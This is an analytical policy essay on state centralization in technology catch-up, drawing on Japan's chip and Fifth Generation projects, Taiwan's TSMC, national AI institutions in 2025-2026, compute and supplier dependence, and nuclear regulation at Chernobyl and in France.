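In 1975 Japanese computer makers expected IBM to launch a new kind of computer by 1980. The machine was rumored to use very large-scale integrated circuits, or VLSI, which fit far more components onto each chip. Politicians in the ruling party proposed a joint laboratory to catch up. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983) reports that the companies opposed the idea and that even the industry ministry, MITI, was skeptical. The companies joined because they wanted the subsidies.

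From 1976 to 1980 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba lent most of the roughly 100 researchers at the laboratory. The companies first spent about half a year arguing over where to put it. They settled on a wing of NEC's research center, with its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage, according to *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004). The researchers worked on problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and understanding impurities in the crystals. Each company still designed, made and sold its own chips.

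The project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI. It led to more than 1,000 patent applications, 16% of them from researchers at different companies working together. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. The laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, thought Japan had caught up with IBM and passed it in a few narrow areas.

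Sakakibara gives the most credit to the joint laboratory. Researchers from rival companies talked constantly there, but exchanged little information in the project's other laboratories, which were scattered among the companies. The money also helped, as did a target and deadline that everyone knew and the companies' earlier experience with government projects. By the mid-1970s there were also many promising ideas for making such chips, so a large team could test them systematically instead of having to come up with one first.

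None of this shows what the five companies would have achieved separately. The money was modest by American standards, since Bell Laboratories alone reportedly committed 1,500 people and $117 million to VLSI. METI estimates that subsidies to the five firms and the project came to at most 0.5% of the firms' sales, so it is hard to credit the state with most of their later growth. Sigurdson also credits the firms' quality control and their ability to invest profits from other businesses in chips. Some insiders told him that the project benefited only equipment makers and neglected software and microprocessors, the chips that perform a computer's calculations.

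The project's main technical forecast, that manufacturers would need electron beams to draw the finest lines in the 1980s, was also wrong. The older optical method kept improving, and Nikon and Canon, which had supplied the project without belonging to it, took much of the world market with optical machines. A single state chipmaker might have committed its factories to electron beams, but the five companies were free to use whatever worked. The research on crystals and testing was probably useful with either method.

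The political scientist Scott Callon doubts that there was much cooperation. MIT Technology Review summarizes his argument that the public harmony of such Japanese projects hid "an underlying reality of fierce competition and conflict." If so, the project was less centralized than its organization chart suggested, which may have helped it.

### Taiwan's laboratory and its spinoffs

Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. Three years later, ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent about forty engineers there for training. The process was already behind the state of the art, which made it cheaper and easier to learn. ITRI ran a small practice factory, whose chips went into products such as electronic watches.

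The institute then gave much of this, including engineers and technology, to two companies it spun off, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980 and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had been running ITRI. The government supplied about 48% of TSMC's capital and the Dutch company Philips 27.5%. Private Taiwanese investors provided the rest, some only after officials pressed them.

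TSMC made only chips that other firms had designed, and no large company had built its whole business on that before. Chip designers no longer needed their own factories, and hundreds of small design companies became customers. TSMC grew into the world's leading manufacturer of advanced chips, while the state's ownership stake shrank to a small minority.

Central control did more in Taiwan than in Japan, because the state paid for the first technology, trained the people and took much of the financial risk. Private investors were reluctant, which suggests that TSMC would have started later or smaller without state support. But ITRI never had a monopoly, and UMC became a direct competitor of TSMC. Not every venture worked as planned. Vanguard, another ITRI spinoff, entered the memory chip business in 1994 and later left it. Taiwan also had close ties to the United States and many engineers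 who had trained or worked there, advantages that a government cannot create in a few years.

### Japan tries to invent

After the chip project, Japan's planners began a more ambitious one, the Fifth Generation project, which ran for ten years from 1982. Its goal was to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Its researchers chose a style of programming based on formal logic and designed special machines that ran it on many processors at once.

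Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that the special machines could not compete. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report that the government had spent $400 million on the project and was offering the software free to anyone. According to the report, the project's choices had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had moved in a different direction. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, acknowledged that people were criticizing it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

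Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project answer that critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it aimed to do basic research for the whole world, not to make industry more competitive. The historian Colin Garvey finds that it planned no commercial products and that American experts had exaggerated the threat. Tick (1992), an American computer scientist who had worked at the project's institute, concedes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that the hardware was uncompetitive but thinks the project trained a generation of researchers and taught rival companies to talk to each other. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agree that it spread knowledge widely but doubt that it was a good model for later projects. The training was valuable, though the state could perhaps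 have provided it without committing to one kind of machine.

Software offers a better comparison, because MITI backed a joint software project at almost the same time as the chip laboratory. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes how 17 firms set out in 1976 to build an automated "software factory," with 7.5 billion yen over five years. They chose PL/I, a programming language that never became widely popular. They also wrote tools for submitting a whole program and waiting for the result, just as programmers were moving to screens where they could correct their work as they went. After two years without progress, the directors let each firm build what it needed. The firms finished about 20 tools and used a few themselves.

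The country, the ministry and the period were the same as for the chip project, so national culture or the talent of officials can't explain the difference. Money might, since the chip project had nearly ten times as much. But a much cheaper effort from 1966 and several later ones also achieved little, and Cusumano traces their problems partly to technologies and markets that were still changing. The TRON project, which a University of Tokyo professor started without government sponsorship, also struggled because few users wanted to rewrite their existing programs, despite its excellent design. Private planners can misjudge a market too, though they have less power to make a whole country follow them.

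### How well Frey's rule fits

The Japanese cases are close to what Frey would predict, though his own account of Japan is broader. By 1980, Japan's coordinated manufacturers had made their autoworkers 17% more productive than American ones, mostly by refining existing products. But the same close ties between firms kept newcomers out when software became more important than hardware.

The other countries fit less well. The table sorts the programs by whether their planners had a proven technique to copy.

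| Program | What the state centralized | Proven technique? | Outcome | Fit with Frey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copies of IBM | Ownership, design and investment | Yes | Common standards, backward machines | Poor |
| Zelenograd | Ownership and investment | Mostly | Close behind until about 1980, then decline | Partial |
| India's ECIL | Ownership and entry | Yes | Private firms overtook it | Poor |
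| Brazil's reserved market | Imports and entry | Yes | Three to five years behind | Poor |
| Japan's chip project | Some research and funding | Mostly | Caught up | Good |
| Taiwan's ITRI and TSMC | Early research, licensing and much of the capital | Yes, then no | Caught up, then led | Good, then poor |
| Japan's software factory | Research topics and funding | No | A few tools | Good |
| Fifth Generation | Research direction and funding | No | Trained researchers, uncompetitive machines | Good |

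Brazil is the clearest exception to Frey's rule, which suggests that a guided economy should do well at copying well-known designs. Brazilian firms were copying well-known American designs and remained years behind. Frey could fairly reply that Brazil closed its market without coordinating anyone inside it, but the Soviet Union coordinated the copying of an equally well-known design and did no better, so a proven technique evidently isn't enough. The successful programs concentrated research or early finance and left firms free to sell abroad and buy foreign equipment, while the disappointing ones restricted who could make or import computers.

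TSMC does not fit the other half of the rule well, because its business model was untested and its largest shareholder was a government. Neither does the ARPANET, since public money paid for it and nobody knew in advance that it would work. In both cases, however, the state paid without choosing every technical step. Frey himself credits the American government with opening the computer market by making IBM sell software separately from its machines and by breaking up AT&T's telephone monopoly. Strong national authority over competition can therefore help spread control over invention.

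The evidence from these eight programs is only suggestive. Japan and Taiwan were American allies and the Soviet Union was under embargo, which may have affected the outcomes more than anything in the table. Hindsight also affects the third column. In 1976 many engineers doubted that anyone could overcome the obstacles to VLSI, so the chip project looked riskier then than it does now. To use Frey's rule, a government has to identify which kind of problem it faces before the answer is obvious.

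### Without the benchmark scores

Frey also cited recent AI results to argue that leaving AI to a few "national champions" with huge computers was a mistake. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 yet scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. Methods that search for a short program to solve each puzzle had scored above 20%.

These scores no longer support him. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model passed 75% on the original test in December 2024, about nine months before his article appeared. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), reports that o3 scored only 3% on a harder successor. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on that successor, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It also scored 100% on the newest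 version, ARC-AGI-3, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one.

Bigger models were only part of the reason. From o3 onward, OpenAI also used a new method, training its models to reason at length before answering. This is consistent with Frey's belief that progress needs fresh ideas, but his belief that the largest developers are unlikely to produce them looks much weaker.

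The remaining argument is a general one for trying several approaches when nobody knows which will work, and its strength depends on the resources each attempt needs. Suppose a country could back either one research approach with a 20% chance of success or five independent ones. If each of the five also had a 20% chance, at least one would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But if splitting the compute five ways cut each one's chance to 3%, the figure would be only 14%, and backing one approach would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show why Frey's case depends on how much scale matters. This is most important in small countries, where one-fifth of the national compute may be too little for any serious attempt.

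A latecomer can avoid part of this problem by sharing the machines and letting separate teams decide what to run on them, much as the Japanese companies shared a laboratory and kept their own products. But it would have to work faster than Japan, whose planners had four years because they expected IBM's new computer to take about that long. Open-weight AI models now trail the best public ones by only a few months, so a country that spent four years matching today's leading model would finish long after anyone could download a better one.

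## AI institutions in latecomer states in 2025 and 2026

No major latecomer has given one body a monopoly on building AI models. China, the closest to the frontier, relies mainly on private laboratories and controls them by other means. South Korea pays teams of companies to compete, Japan has backed a joint venture with 44 investors, and Saudi Arabia has founded a state-owned company. Most of these programs are a year or two old, so there is much more evidence about their budgets and legal powers than about their results.

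### Beijing and the provinces

China's AI policy follows a pattern from the country's economic reforms, which began in 1978. The economist Chenggang Xu describes the system behind those reforms as "regionally decentralized authoritarian". Party leaders in Beijing appointed and promoted local officials but left them to run most of the economy. Officials who delivered growth had a better chance of promotion, so they competed for factories and investors. They could also try policies that Beijing had not approved for the whole country. Some villages in Anhui province divided their collective land among households in 1978, and the practice spread nationwide after harvests improved.

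The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang calls the process "directed improvisation", because central leaders set goals and limits while local officials worked out what to do with the resources they had. The Soviet Union organized its economy by industry, under national ministries, so a failed experiment in one region could have disrupted factories across the country. Chinese provinces depended less on one another, which made experiments safer.

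American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes much the same arrangement in AI. The central government has an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), and provinces that want a share usually have to add their own money. Cities also compete by offering compute vouchers, which typically pay 30% to 60% of a company's bill for rented processing power. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has offered up to $1.1 million.

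Beijing plans some things nationally, including Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program that has sent computing work from coastal cities to data centers in western provinces since 2022. Land and power are cheap there. American Affairs credits this central planning with making the western provinces specialize, but also states that provinces found their roles without instructions from Beijing. Both claims may be partly true, since Guizhou already had cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate, and the national program helped bring it customers.

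Competition between Chinese provinces can be wasteful, because officials tend to copy whatever seems to impress Beijing. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local projects were always in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province had to develop them.

### Private owners and public money

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, began without state money. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). Its main Chinese competitors include the startups Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI and the internet company Alibaba, none of which is a state enterprise.

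DeepSeek has since raised large sums from outside investors. Its June 2026 round raised $7.4 billion, according to *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026). Liang led that round himself, which secured his control, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

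China's technology sector depends heavily on state money, according to Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier. That figure covers far more than AI, though, and dates from the year before Liang founded DeepSeek, so it shows how much of Chinese finance the state can influence without establishing how much of the leading laboratories it owns.

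### Steering instead of nationalizing

The Chinese state has several ways to control an AI laboratory it doesn't own. Companies must register many public-facing models with the authorities. Rules from 2022 and 2023 cover training data, security assessments and content, and since September 2025 providers have had to label some kinds of synthetic material. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found no single national AI law in China as of August 2026. China instead adds targeted rules to its existing laws on data and cybersecurity, which is quick but makes the limits of the state's power harder to see.

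The government can also favor companies when it allocates compute or buys AI services, and it can arrange partnerships with state enterprises. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" because these tools give Beijing most of what it would want from ownership. A takeover might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make a laboratory valuable. Beijing would consider a takeover mainly in an emergency, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or an American breakthrough that Chinese firms could not match. Even then, it would probably start with stricter licenses and direct orders.

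The difference between steering and ownership matters to the country as a whole, because several laboratories can pursue different ideas and the failure of one does not stop the others. It can still look small to a company that needs the state's permission, chips and purchases. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which fits this arrangement well. Beijing has centralized much of the power to make rules and stop deployments, shares allocation with local governments and private investors, and mostly does not interfere with ownership.

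### Is China recentralizing?

Frey argued in September 2025 that Beijing was withdrawing the freedom that had made its reforms work. He reported that licenses, credit and contracts increasingly went to politically reliable conglomerates, and that provincial experiments had declined as officials pursued crude targets such as patent counts. He warned that innovative firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, have to devote money and attention to finding political allies.

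DeepSeek's October round is consistent with that warning, since the company started outside the state's network and now has state-backed investors. But DeepSeek may simply have needed the money. Chinese authorities also showed their power over private deals when they blocked Meta's purchase of the startup Manus. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus has since raised $500 million, so the veto did not ruin the company.

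The evidence on the provinces is mixed. Cities are clearly still competing, but outbidding one another with the same kind of voucher tests little that is new. Frey could therefore be right that experimentation has declined even though competition has not, but he gives no figures for AI that would settle the matter. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that by mid-2026 frontier work in China had spread from DeepSeek to several other laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with a severe loss of dynamism so far. But tighter control might take years to slow innovation.

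Xu is now pessimistic as well. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that the party can mobilize resources for an occasional breakthrough, but that an industrial revolution needs a long series of breakthroughs, secure property rights, and customers who can afford the results. They blame the party's control of resources for China's weak consumer demand. Their point about demand is serious because a good model does little for an economy whose firms have no reason to buy it.

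Their historical argument is weaker. They write that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, but when Britain's began, only a small minority of men could vote. Their argument also concerns whether China can lead an industrial revolution, whereas most latecomers would be happy to benefit from one that started elsewhere.

### A study of 24 overperformers

Pierre Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, looked for countries that were better prepared for AI than their economies would predict. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* summarizes the study. It uses the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Mandon compared each score with a measure of economic complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research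 are. In simplified form,

overperformance = actual readiness − (α + β × economic complexity)

The part in parentheses is a country's predicted readiness, given its complexity. A country counted as an overperformer if it scored well above that prediction and passed a threshold for its income group. The overperformers included ten rich countries, such as Singapore, South Korea and Japan, seven upper-middle-income countries, including China, and seven poorer ones, including India, Ghana and Viet Nam. Rwanda was the only low-income country on the list.

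Regulation and ethics distinguished the overperformers most at every income level. Mandon therefore advises poorer countries to start with a small AI governance body and a good privacy law, which cost much less than data centers. The advice may be sensible, but the finding partly reflects how the index is built. A country that passes a privacy law gets a higher readiness score even if its skills, networks and research stay the same and nobody uses AI any better as a result.

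The index also does not measure safety or results. Its 2023 scores predate nearly all the programs that latecomers now run. The United Arab Emirates, which had the world's highest rate of AI use in early 2026, is not on the list of overperformers.

Mandon describes three ways in which these countries coordinate their AI policy. In Singapore and Rwanda, central agencies lead. In Malaysia and Kazakhstan, the state provides rules and infrastructure while private companies do most of the work. Malaysia, for example, requires employers to pay a levy that funds training. In India, ministries, state governments and companies act fairly independently within national guidelines.

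Even the "state-led" model is far from a state monopoly. Singapore's central agencies coordinate policy across ministries, but its main AI frameworks are voluntary. All three models appear among the overperformers, which suggests that none is necessary for a high score. This doesn't show which works best, because we would also need to know how often each model appears among countries that scored badly. Mandon also warns against copying the models. Singapore's approach relies on decades of trust between government and industry, which another country could not create by setting up the same agencies.

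### Who builds the models

South Korea and Japan have similar industries but organized their national AI projects very differently. South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project makes teams of companies compete for government support. The government chose five teams in 2025 and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. It attached similar conditions to cheap loans in the 1970s, but foreign customers judged the companies' exports then, whereas the government's own judges now assess the models.

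Japan has concentrated its effort on a new company called Noetra. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Noetra's investors and research partners include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and it is building models for robots and factories. It plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. Japan's successful chip project of the 1970s also brought rivals together, but it lasted four years and had a fairly clear target, while Noetra's managers have to guess what a good robot model will look like in 2030.

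India leaves model-building to private firms such as Sarvam. The Gulf states come closest to state ownership. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025 to build data centers and models. In the United Arab Emirates, a state fund and members of the ruling family are major shareholders in the AI company G42, though Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in 2024.

State ownership has not freed the Emirates from foreign control. Their 2025 partnership with the United States gives them access to advanced American chips, but they had to accept export controls and limits on working with China, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). Expanding a state-owned AI company can therefore still require another government's permission.

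### Who supplies money and compute

All of these governments help pay for compute, but most have far less to spend than American companies do. The $1.14 billion IndiaAI Mission had made more than 38,000 AI chips available through its public portal by March 2026. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea's government and companies plan to install more than 260,000, most of them outside the state project. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and separately put S$270 million into its national supercomputing center and related training.

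The European Union is trying to pool resources across 27 countries. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", its name for very large computing centers. A tender it opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven gigafactories, and organizers hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings notes that five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, so the public money in the tender is less than 2% of what those companies may spend that year.

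Europe's AI gigafactories face funding problems, and member states also argue over where to put them and whose companies should benefit. A single government could settle such arguments faster, but it might settle them badly, for example by choosing a site to please a powerful region. The first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028.

### Rules and the power to stop a system

The European Union has the strictest AI law of the group. Its AI Act bans some uses and imposes duties on developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, and fines for banned uses can reach 7% of worldwide revenue. But power is divided between Brussels and the member states. In 2026, the EU changed the timetable for several of the duties for high-risk systems.

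South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care, and separately "high-performance" models, which it defines partly by whether training took at least 10²⁶ operations. The science minister can order companies to stop violations, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Some foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom regulators can contact.

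Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. The government can ask for information, give guidance and name companies that do not cooperate, but the act contains no fines or criminal penalties. India's 2025 AI guidelines are voluntary. India's data protection law is binding, though most of its duties take effect in phases. The Indian government has also used an older internet law to block foreign apps, including TikTok in 2020.

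| | Model builders | Money and compute | Rules | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mostly private companies | Central and local governments, private investors | Many binding regulations | Strong |
| South Korea | Competing private teams | Government for the national project, companies for most of the rest | Binding AI law | Orders and small fines |
| Japan | Private companies and a joint venture | Government and private investors | AI law without penalties | Mainly advice and publicity |
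| India | Private companies | Government mission and private investors | Binding data law, voluntary AI guidelines | Older internet law |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | State-linked companies, with foreign partners | State funds and foreign partners | Data laws and AI guidelines | Strong over companies they own |
| European Union | Private companies | EU, member states and private investors | Binding AI law, partly delayed | Withdrawal orders and large fines |

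South Korea's program is the only one whose results outsiders can easily count. Its science ministry reported that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 had joined Epoch AI's list of notable models. The ministry counted eight for all of 2025, compared with 35 for China and 59 for the United States. That is impressive for a country of South Korea's size, but four in half a year is the same pace as in 2025. Some of the Korean models may have come from companies outside the national project.

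None of this can show whether more or less central control would have worked better. South Korea already had strong technology companies, and Noetra's first major model is not yet due. Comparing the two countries' projects will be more useful around 2030, if both are still running.

### What it costs to follow

Using AI of a given quality is becoming much cheaper. Prabhakar and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the two years to late 2024, the price of a query to a model of constant quality dropped by a factor of more than 280, or almost 17-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate,

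cost after t years = cost today / 13ᵗ

A task that costs $1 million today would cost about $277,000 in six months and $77,000 in a year. This decline applies only to using models that were once the best. The leading companies keep spending more to build new ones.

A latecomer can also download models instead of renting access to them. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier range from about three months to eight or more. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the online marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models. *Virtual Fireside*, from the newsletter aiproem, attributes their popularity to price rather than superior ability.

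Cheap, recent models weaken the case for a state laboratory that tries to reproduce them, because a better model will probably be free before the laboratory finishes. Such a laboratory can still be worthwhile if it trains engineers or serves a language that foreign developers neglect. It also provides some insurance in case Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, which they could do at any time.

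Chips and electricity are harder to get. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and all other countries 10%, according to the Tony Blair Institute, and only 32 countries have data centers designed for AI. Even China is short of advanced chips because of American export controls. According to American Affairs, the AI computing capacity of Guizhou, a major data center province, is equivalent to about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis.

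These shortages strengthen the case for pooling compute. A government can order chips in bulk, connect a large site to the power grid and share it among universities and small firms that could not build their own. Gerschenkron thought latecomers needed the state for large, indivisible investments of this kind. Public compute may also keep its value better than a public model, because better methods let old chips do more, while a better model makes an old one nearly worthless.

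A national compute authority that pooled purchases could negotiate better terms with Nvidia or Washington than a dozen small buyers could, but it would also give a foreign government a single target for pressure. If several companies held chips under different contracts, a dispute with one might leave the others running. Governments could get much of the benefit of pooling by buying jointly while spreading ownership and control of the machines.

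The size of the pool should depend on its purpose. Suppose a government expects a 5% chance each year of losing access to foreign models for three months, at a cost of $2 billion a month. Its expected loss is $300 million a year (0.05 × 3 × $2 billion). If a public data center running downloaded models could prevent half of that loss, it would be worth up to $150 million a year as insurance. These figures are invented, but a budget of that size would pay for a modest backup, not an attempt to reach the frontier. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were temporary, and a hospital would have needed only an adequate substitute until they ended.

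A latecomer can also gain more from using AI well than from owning more of it. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) recommends choosing two or three industries where a country is already strong. Bangladesh, for instance, could use computer vision to find faults in clothing. This requires factory data and trained staff more than a national model, and garment makers probably know better than a ministry where the faults occur.

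Governments can use purchasing to help AI developers without much new spending. Brookings estimates that public authorities in the EU buy goods and services worth about €2 trillion a year, 200 times the public money in the gigafactory tender. Long-term orders from hospitals and railways could give European developers customers and useful data. But a government that promises to buy only from domestic firms may end up with expensive, outdated software, as Brazilian computer buyers did in the 1980s.

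### Buying independence from a supplier

Companies now sell products to governments that want sovereign AI. Nvidia offers national "AI factories", while Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" clouds for Europe. The Tony Blair Institute warns that such products can make a country look independent while increasing its dependence. A foreign company may still supply the chips, software, updates and training for a data center on the country's own soil.

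*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the oil industry. In the early twentieth century, British and American companies obtained concessions in the Middle East, which gave them exclusive rights to the oil under large areas of land. Governments gained more formal ownership in the 1970s, but many lacked the skill to check what the companies were doing. Local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad, so countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalized their oil.

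Iran's experience shows that ownership can be of little use without skills and customers. Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, but the British staff left, Britain organized a boycott, and exports almost stopped until 1954. Saudi Arabia bought the American company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept many of its foreign staff while it trained Saudis to replace them. It ended up with full ownership of a working company. Training explains only part of the difference, because the boycott did much of the damage in Iran, but a country that depends on imported chips could face a boycott too.

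Yew and colleagues see similar habits forming in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, partly on its own tools. Developers can use its NeMo software for free, but they need a license to run the tools in a commercial service. Licenses start at $4,500 per chip per year, so a buyer with 10,000 chips would owe $45 million a year at that price. Many of the skills taught would transfer to other systems, but a country whose engineers know only one supplier's tools will find it expensive to switch suppliers.

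The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies needed access to the oil under a particular country, which gave its government bargaining power once it learned to use it. AI suppliers bring the valuable product with them, so most latecomers have less to bargain with. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are exceptions, because American companies need their memory chips, materials and chipmaking machines. On the other hand, a supplier can't take back an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, whereas an oil company could withdraw its tankers and engineers.

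Nationalizing a local AI company would not reduce these dependencies, and a state monopoly could make them worse if it made the whole country rely on one foreign supplier. Contracts may help more. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, recommend clauses that prevent suppliers from locking governments in. Yew and colleagues also propose measuring how much skill a supplier passes on, much as Aramco now scores its suppliers on local training, research and pay.

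Even a good contract leaves practical obstacles to changing cloud providers. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential service may have to do to leave one: rewrite its applications, transfer its data, replace its login and monitoring systems, rebuild its customized models and retrain its staff. A government could test its independence by moving one important service to another supplier and measuring how long it takes.

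## Outcomes other than growth: safety and political freedom

A government can raise output and exports while running dangerous plants or jailing its critics. Nearly all the evidence on Russia, East Asia and the computing programs concerns output, exports or technical progress, so it leaves out what many advocates of central control care about most. Civilian nuclear power provides some evidence on safety, and the later history of South Korea, Taiwan and the Soviet Union provides some on political freedom.

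### Why growth figures miss safety

Disasters are too rare to affect most growth studies. Suppose one way of running a dangerous industry carries a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and another carries 0.5%. Over thirty years, a country using the safer method has a 97% chance of avoiding disaster, and a country using the riskier one has an 86% chance. In about five cases out of six, neither country has a disaster, and an economist comparing their growth would see no sign that one method is riskier.

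GDP is also a poor measure of a disaster's damage. It includes the money a government spends on cleanup and leaves out the harm to people in neighboring countries.

Nuclear power is a better test because countries have put much the same dangerous technology under very different owners and inspectors. Official inquiries have also recorded which warnings people received and what they did about them, so we can compare those responses as well as the handful of accidents.

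### The Soviet state inspects itself

The Soviet state designed, owned and inspected its reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for designing and building nuclear plants, and the power ministry was one of the bodies that ran them. Rostechnadzor's *History*, a timeline from Russia's present regulator, states that the first special inspectorate for nuclear safety was set up in 1972 inside the Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

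Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, had two serious flaws. Under some conditions, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. The rods that were supposed to slow the reaction had graphite sections attached below them. When a rod was lowered from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

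On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor had withdrawn almost all the control rods during a test when power surged and destroyed the reactor. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but reinserting the rods probably made it worse. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the staff had caused the accident by breaking rules, and an international group of safety advisers found this plausible. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, the advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on Soviet supervision.

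Soviet engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had exposed other weaknesses, yet the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The design also violated Soviet safety rules. In 1975 three supervisory bodies approved the plant's safety report, which listed none of the violations. One of the three belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

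The government did separate the inspectors from that ministry before the accident, in July 1983 according to Rostechnadzor and in 1984 according to a Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) reports that two state inspectors examined the plant in 1983 and warned that this type of reactor would eventually have a serious accident. Nobody heeded the warning, and although the inspectors' new committee was formally separate, it could not force two powerful ministries to act.

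State ownership also made it harder to establish the truth afterwards, because a fault in the design would implicate the state. The engineer who led the Soviet regulator's own inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that his superior had approved the inquiry but warned of serious political consequences.

Some of what went wrong at Chernobyl was not due to central ownership. When the operators could not reach the planned power level, they changed the test on the spot, and staff at a private plant might have done the same. A single owner had been able to leave the fault in every RBMK reactor for years, but it could also order repairs at all of them once its leaders wanted them. Soviet officials told the IAEA's advisers that after the accident they cut the control rods' insertion time to 12 seconds and fitted extra safety rods at all the remaining RBMK reactors.

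### France before and after independence

France also relied on one state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), which built most of its reactors in a few standard series from the 1970s onward. Fuel melted in older reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, but France has had no accident nearly as severe as Chernobyl.

For most of that time, until 2006, the French regulator answered to ministers, including the minister for industry, as World Nuclear News' *France's new safety authority begins work* describes. Because of the Chernobyl accident, many people believed the regulator should be more independent of the industry. A parliamentary report recommended independence in 1998, and the government considered the idea in 1999 but dropped it. A law of June 2006 created an independent Nuclear Safety Authority, ASN. It had five commissioners with six-year terms, who could be removed only in unusual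 circumstances. ASN could suspend a plant's operation, but the government still decided whether to allow new plants.

ASN says that French supervision already matched the best international practice in 1998. ASN had an interest in praising its predecessor, whose director became ASN's first head. But if the claim is even roughly right, legal independence can't explain France's record before 2006. That record is more likely due to EDF's engineers, the inspectors' technical skill and the ministers' willingness to listen.

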